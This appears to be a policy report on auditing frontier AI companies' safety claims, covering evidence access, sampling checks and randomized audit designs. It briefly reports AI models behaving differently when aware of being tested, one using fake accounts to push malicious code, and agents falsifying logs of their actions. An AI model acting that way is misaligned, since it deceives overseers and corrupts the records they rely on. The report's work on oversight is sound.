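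Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being tested. More runs of the same test would give a more precise estimate of the misbehaviour rate, but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

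### What does each check require?

How much a sample can verify depends on the evidence the auditor can see for each claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organisation. At the fourth level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

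Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, because it gives the auditor more non-public information and relies less on the company's own claims. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

They don't apply these levels to sampling, but the consequences are fairly clear. An auditor at the first level can rerun a test on a model the company supplies and check whether the company's documents are consistent with each other. Checking a claim such as "we ran this test once" probably requires the second level, because the auditor has to search the company's systems for other runs. Even then, a clean sample can't rule out that the company carefully falsified its logs.

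The most useful records are those the company's systems produce automatically for other purposes. Engineers need accurate logs to do their jobs, whereas a manager who writes a summary for the auditor can choose what to leave out.

| Claim | What the auditor has to see | Record not written for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the model that is on sale | The files of both versions | Digital fingerprints of each version, made when it was saved |
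| The company ran the test once | A list of all test runs | Records of computing time |
| The monitoring caught 70% of forbidden actions | The model, prompts, tools and scoring code | Complete transcripts of every attempt |
| The filters were always on | Settings for customers, contractors and staff | Automatic logs of every change to the settings |
| The safety team approved the release in advance | Minutes and messages | Dates on the original messages |

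A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code. If the tested model and the released model have the same fingerprint, they are the same model. The auditor can confirm this without seeing the model's contents.

Records of computing time are the best protection against selective reporting. Ten runs of a test use about ten times as much computing time as one, so an auditor who finds ten runs in the records and one in the safety report can ask about the other nine. The company could delete its own records, but a cloud provider would still have its billing records. Third-party records made hidden income much easier to catch in Denmark, and they could do the same for hidden test runs. Companies that own their data centres have no such outside record, and a very small test could go unnoticed among thousands of other jobs.

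Logs can also be wrong even when no person has been dishonest. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of what they had done. Developers should therefore store logs where the models can't change them, and the auditor should always verify this protection.

### Who controls the evidence?

Developers have begun to let outsiders see more of these records. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI's more limited pilot with four organisations offers assessors some of the material its researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Researchers told NPR that this fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

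Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms that would restrict a sampling check. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it.

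If an auditor randomly selected a claim and OpenAI refused access to the evidence, the auditor could not check that claim. Transluce's agreement partly addresses this by allowing Transluce to report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. In a sampling audit, the published results should count each refusal as a failed check. A company could still withhold evidence, but each refusal would raise its reported error rate.

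Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, works under another restriction. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. According to Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. The auditor can still use conversations to decide where to look, but has to base the published finding on a record or a rerun.

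Redaction is harder to avoid. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern because faster AI development is part of the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions leave readers unable to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

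Publishing an error rate discloses much less. An auditor could report that it checked 50 claims, confirmed 45, found two false and was refused the evidence for three, without revealing how the developer trains its models. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would know how often the developer's figures had been wrong.

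## Do results from villages, factories and taxpayers carry over to AI companies?

The idea of rechecking a random sample of results comes from an experiment on Indian factories, which have little in common with an AI developer. This difference raises the question of external validity, which EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* explains as whether a cause still has the same effect when the people, settings, treatments and outcomes change.

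The reasons audits worked in the experiments probably carry over to AI better than the size of the effects does. The results are least likely to carry over where nobody can measure the risk well or where the body in charge doesn't apply the rules.

### A result that held in one half of a trial and failed in the other

Several trials in developing countries had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested this at 192 state primary schools across all eight Kenyan provinces. A lottery gave 64 schools a contract teacher through the charity World Vision and 64 a teacher through the government, on the same contract terms. The other 64 got no extra teacher.

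Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in World Vision's schools, so the earlier result held in very different parts of the country. Scores did not detectably rise in the government's schools. The lottery makes it fairly certain that the organisation in charge mattered, but why it mattered is less clear. The government was planning to hire 18,000 contract teachers, and the national teachers' union fought the plan, which may have made teachers doubt that their jobs depended on their performance. The government's schools also received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer for their pay.

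Attendance checks in the Indian district of Udaipur worked better for teachers than for nurses. IPA's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* describes a study of 113 informal education centres. Where cameras recorded teachers' attendance and their pay depended on it, absences fell and pupils got about 30% more days of teaching. The nurses' scheme was undermined because the local health administration did not care much whether they came to work. According to J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, such incentives quickly break down if supervisors have any discretion over applying them.

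In another Indian scheme, which the government had designed itself, officials were supposed to deduct leave days from health workers who broke the attendance rules. They didn't, according to *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a presentation by the economist Rema Hanna. Each penalty had to pass through several layers of appeal, and officials, already short of staff, were reluctant to upset the workers they had. Even the monitoring went ahead only because the researchers kept pushing for it.

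*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2020) also found across many development programmes that those run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. Vivalt's summary of an early draft, *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, measured how far a single study's result typically lay from the average for the same kind of programme and outcome. The median gap was a little under 50% of the average, and the mean gap was about 80%. The data cover programmes such as cash transfers and deworming, so they are only a rough guide to audits, but they are a good reason not to expect any single result to repeat exactly.

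The Gujarat result should be discounted more than most of the others because researchers assigned the auditors and paid them with money the researchers had raised. Brazil's audit agency, Denmark's tax authority and California's workplace inspectors ran their own audits. A state that copies the Gujarat rules for AI would have to assign and pay the auditors itself every year, over the objections of some of the companies.

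### Six rich companies

Olken's experiment covered 608 villages, and the main Ugandan comparison covered 187 health centres. There are only six or so leading AI developers, so it is hard to run a new experiment on whole companies, but the old results could still apply to them.

A more serious problem is that the experiments measured average effects. Suppose audits stop all cheating in half of organisations and have no effect in the rest. Across 600 villages, a government would see cheating fall by about half and might be satisfied. Among six developers, if each has an even chance of being the kind that responds, the chance that at least one does not is

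*1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%*

One careless developer could cause a catastrophe, so a regulator has to know how each company responds. It can learn this only from each company's record over time.

Developers are also richer, better advised and more powerful than village officials. The cases of the Kenyan union and the Udaipur health administration suggest that powerful opponents do most damage by weakening how a rule is applied. AI developers have more ways to do this, since they can lobby legislators, contest fines in court and hire a regulator's best staff. The experiments may therefore overstate what AI audits would achieve, unless the law leaves little room to negotiate who gets audited and what happens after a bad result.

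In some ways, though, wealth makes a developer easier to audit than a village. Many Indonesian villages kept poor records, while a developer's computers automatically log much of what happens. A rich company also can't claim that it couldn't afford a safety test.

### A disaster that may happen only once

Olken could measure the missing gravel after a road was finished, and inspectors in Gujarat could measure the smoke. But the worst harms that safety frameworks are meant to prevent may happen once or never, so auditors may have no comparable outcome to measure.

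Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and audits would halve it. A trial would need about 9,300 developer-years, half with audits and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six developers, that would take more than 1,500 years.

Experiments on AI audits will therefore have to measure something more common than disasters, such as skipped tests or switched-off safeguards. This is reasonable only if fewer skipped tests make a disaster less likely, and improving an intermediate step does not always improve the final outcome. When the Udaipur scheme did get more nurses to come to work, the number of patients did not rise. In Uganda's second clinic trial, treatment improved slightly but child deaths did not fall.

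The link is probably strongest for safeguards that directly block harm, such as controls on who can copy a model's weights. It is weaker for a test whose result nobody would act on. Before choosing an outcome to measure in a trial, researchers should ask what the company would do differently if the test went badly.

### When nobody agrees what "safe" means

The auditors in Indonesia knew what a sound road looked like. Brundage and colleagues consider meaningful safety standards, with strong incentives to comply, a precondition for auditing AI. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that standards written today are unlikely to be good enough in a year, because models and the ways people use them change so fast. They propose a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date, and want auditors to examine how a company develops a model as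 well as the finished product.

Measuring what models can do is also becoming harder, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly reached the top of the test, which had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

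If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model above 24 hours, an auditor could not have told from these figures whether the promise applied.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because people have to complete them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. Some of the most worrying abilities can't be scored automatically. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that can't be scored this way to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

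The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Changes in a model's time horizon may be easier to audit than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while their doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects two models equally cancels out when an auditor compares them. A framework could therefore require new tests whenever a model's time horizon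 is twice that of the last model the company fully tested. The comparison would not show how dangerous either model was, and it would fail if the error grew with task length.

Developers are looking for other metrics. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

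Better access doesn't always settle the matter either. After its investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra still concluded from the report that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

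These points are a strong objection to applying the road results to claims that a model is below a threshold or that a safeguard is good enough. The objection is much weaker for claims that can be settled by checking records, such as whether the company ran a test or told its board.

### Mistakes that nobody meant to make

Deterrence works on people who are tempted to break a rule, but some AI safety failures happen without any temptation. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts when it searched for cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI left a dangerous run unmonitored because it underestimated the model. On the public evidence, both look like errors, and a higher fine can't make a company aware of a problem it doesn't know about.

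Suppose a developer's safety reports contain 20 faults, of which 15 are mistakes and five are deliberate. If the threat of an audit stopped all the cheating, the 15 mistakes would remain. The threat might also make staff check their work more carefully, but in Indonesia, audited teams stole less while the aspects of the road that depended on skill rather than money did not improve.

Correcting mistakes requires an auditor who can see what the company missed. Brundage and colleagues argue that outside auditors can help both when a developer doesn't fully understand its own systems and when it has commercial reasons to judge them safe. They point out that British and American government testers found problems before release that developers then fixed. These examples aren't randomized, and the developers might have found the problems later anyway, but they show that companies can fix mistakes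 without being threatened. An auditor with the same blind spots as the company will miss the same problems, which is a real danger when both recruit from the same small group of specialists.

A regulator can get some idea of whether a company's false claims are just honest mistakes by comparing claims that let the company release a model with claims that bring it no benefit. Honest mistakes should be about as common in both. If auditors find that 15% of the release claims and 5% of the others are false, carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But release claims may be harder to get right, so the comparison is fairer if auditors match the claims by difficulty.

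### Which lessons depend least on where they came from?

Bates and Glennerster (2017), in *The generalizability puzzle*, suggest judging whether a result will carry over by its mechanism rather than by how similar two places look. They ask what theory is behind the programme, whether local conditions fit that theory, how strong the evidence is for the expected change in behaviour, and whether someone can run the programme well.

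The case for making auditors independent of the companies they audit is good on the first two questions. The theory is simple, and it applies to AI developers because they will hire their own auditors under the White House accord. One randomized experiment and non-randomized findings from credit ratings provide good evidence on behaviour. The answer to the last question is doubtful because no public body yet assigns auditors to AI developers.

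The table ranks the main lessons from least to most dependent on their original setting, not by the strength of the original evidence.

| Lesson | What it needs in a new setting | Fit with AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors are lenient towards clients who can replace them | An auditor that wants more work | Close, wherever the company hires the auditor |
| Findings change little unless somebody acts on them | A rule that is costly to obey | Close for expensive safeguards, weaker for mistakes a company would gladly fix |
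| People get around predictable checks | Behaviour that people can change quickly without leaving a trace | Good for access and settings, poor for decisions in permanent logs |
| Certain audits reduce cheating | A violation that the auditor can recognise and prove | Good for records and dates, poor for whether a model is safe enough |
| People affected can do the checking | A personal stake, a visible fault and somebody with power who responds | Limited mostly to everyday faults |
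| An effect has a particular size | Similar people, penalties, costs and officials | None |

Evidence from several countries and kinds of organisation supports the second and third lessons. Weak penalties may help explain why audits failed to improve Brazilian clinics, and weak enforcement undermined the attendance schemes for Indian health workers. Drivers in Rajasthan, fish sellers in Chile and American local governments all adapted to predictable checks. Since these incentives affect such different groups, they probably affect AI companies too.

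Audits that are certain to happen come fourth because they depend on what the auditor can prove. The experiment on municipal infrastructure grants showed that the result doesn't always repeat, even among governments.

### Experiments that would work with six developers

Researchers can compensate for the small number of companies by randomly selecting claims, auditors or starting dates within each one. Each company is then compared with itself, so differences between companies can't distort the result.

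Every quarter, each developer would list the safety tasks it plans to carry out, such as tests, log reviews and access checks. Once the list was final, a lottery would split it in half. The developer would learn that the regulator's auditors would check every task in one half, and that each task in the other half had a 10% chance of being checked. The most dangerous decisions would stay out of the lottery, because auditors should check those every time.

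At the end of the quarter, a separate research team would check tasks from both halves without knowing which half each task came from. Like Olken's engineers, the team would not share its findings with the regulator, except to report an urgent danger under terms agreed in advance. The outcome would be the share of tasks that the developer had not carried out as described.

If *p₁* is that share in the second half and *p₂* the share in the first, the number of tasks needed in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

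*7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

| Tasks not done as described, without and with a certain check | Tasks needed in each half | Total per developer, with six developers |
|---|---|---|
| 29% and 6% | About 40 | About 13 |
| 20% and 10% | About 200 | About 65 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 | About 145 |

The first row uses a drop as large as the one in Gujarat, which is optimistic. The second row is a more sensible target, and six developers could probably supply 65 tasks each within a year.

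The main threat to validity is that a developer could move staff to the half of the list that auditors will certainly check, and away from the other half. Suppose that without any announcement, it would have failed to do 20% of all tasks properly. After the announcement, the failure rate falls to 10% in the half that will certainly be checked and rises to 25% in the other. The experiment would show a gap of 15 percentage points, although the overall failure rate had fallen by only 2.5 points, to 17.5%.

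Researchers could detect this by also using a lottery each quarter to set the share of tasks that are certain to be checked, say between 20% and 80%. If the remaining tasks got worse as that share rose, the developer would be shifting effort from them to the checked tasks. Researchers could also draw whole teams instead of single tasks, as Olken drew whole subdistricts. That would require more tasks, because people on the same team tend to make the same mistakes. With five tasks per team and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8.

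Randomly assigning auditors to claims would be easiest at a company that already works with several auditors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from multiple organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. A lottery could decide which organisation checks each claim and which claims go to two organisations, with neither knowing about the other's check. If two auditors nearly always agreed about records but often disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, a legislature would know that it could punish breaches shown by records more fairly than breaches that depend on judging a safeguard.

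The same lottery could send half the claims to an auditor the company chose and half to one a public body chose. A third team would recheck a sample and compare the share of false claims each auditor approved. Because there are so few audit firms, a difference might come from one unusually strict firm, so each firm should work in both roles, as some of Gujarat's did.

A regulator that can't introduce six new duties at once could phase them in at six developers over six quarters and set the timetable by lottery. Each developer would start one duty per quarter, and each duty would start at one developer per quarter. Researchers could then study 36 starts instead of six companies. In each quarter, they would compare developers that already had a duty with those that didn't yet have it, because models change too much to compare one year with the next.

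All six companies would have the same duties by the end, which makes the lottery easier to defend as fair. But a company that knew a duty was coming might comply early, and the gap between companies with the duty and those still waiting for it would then understate the effect. The regulator could reduce this problem by announcing each start only a few weeks ahead, if the duty needs little preparation. An urgent duty should apply to everyone at once, even though researchers would then learn less about its effect.
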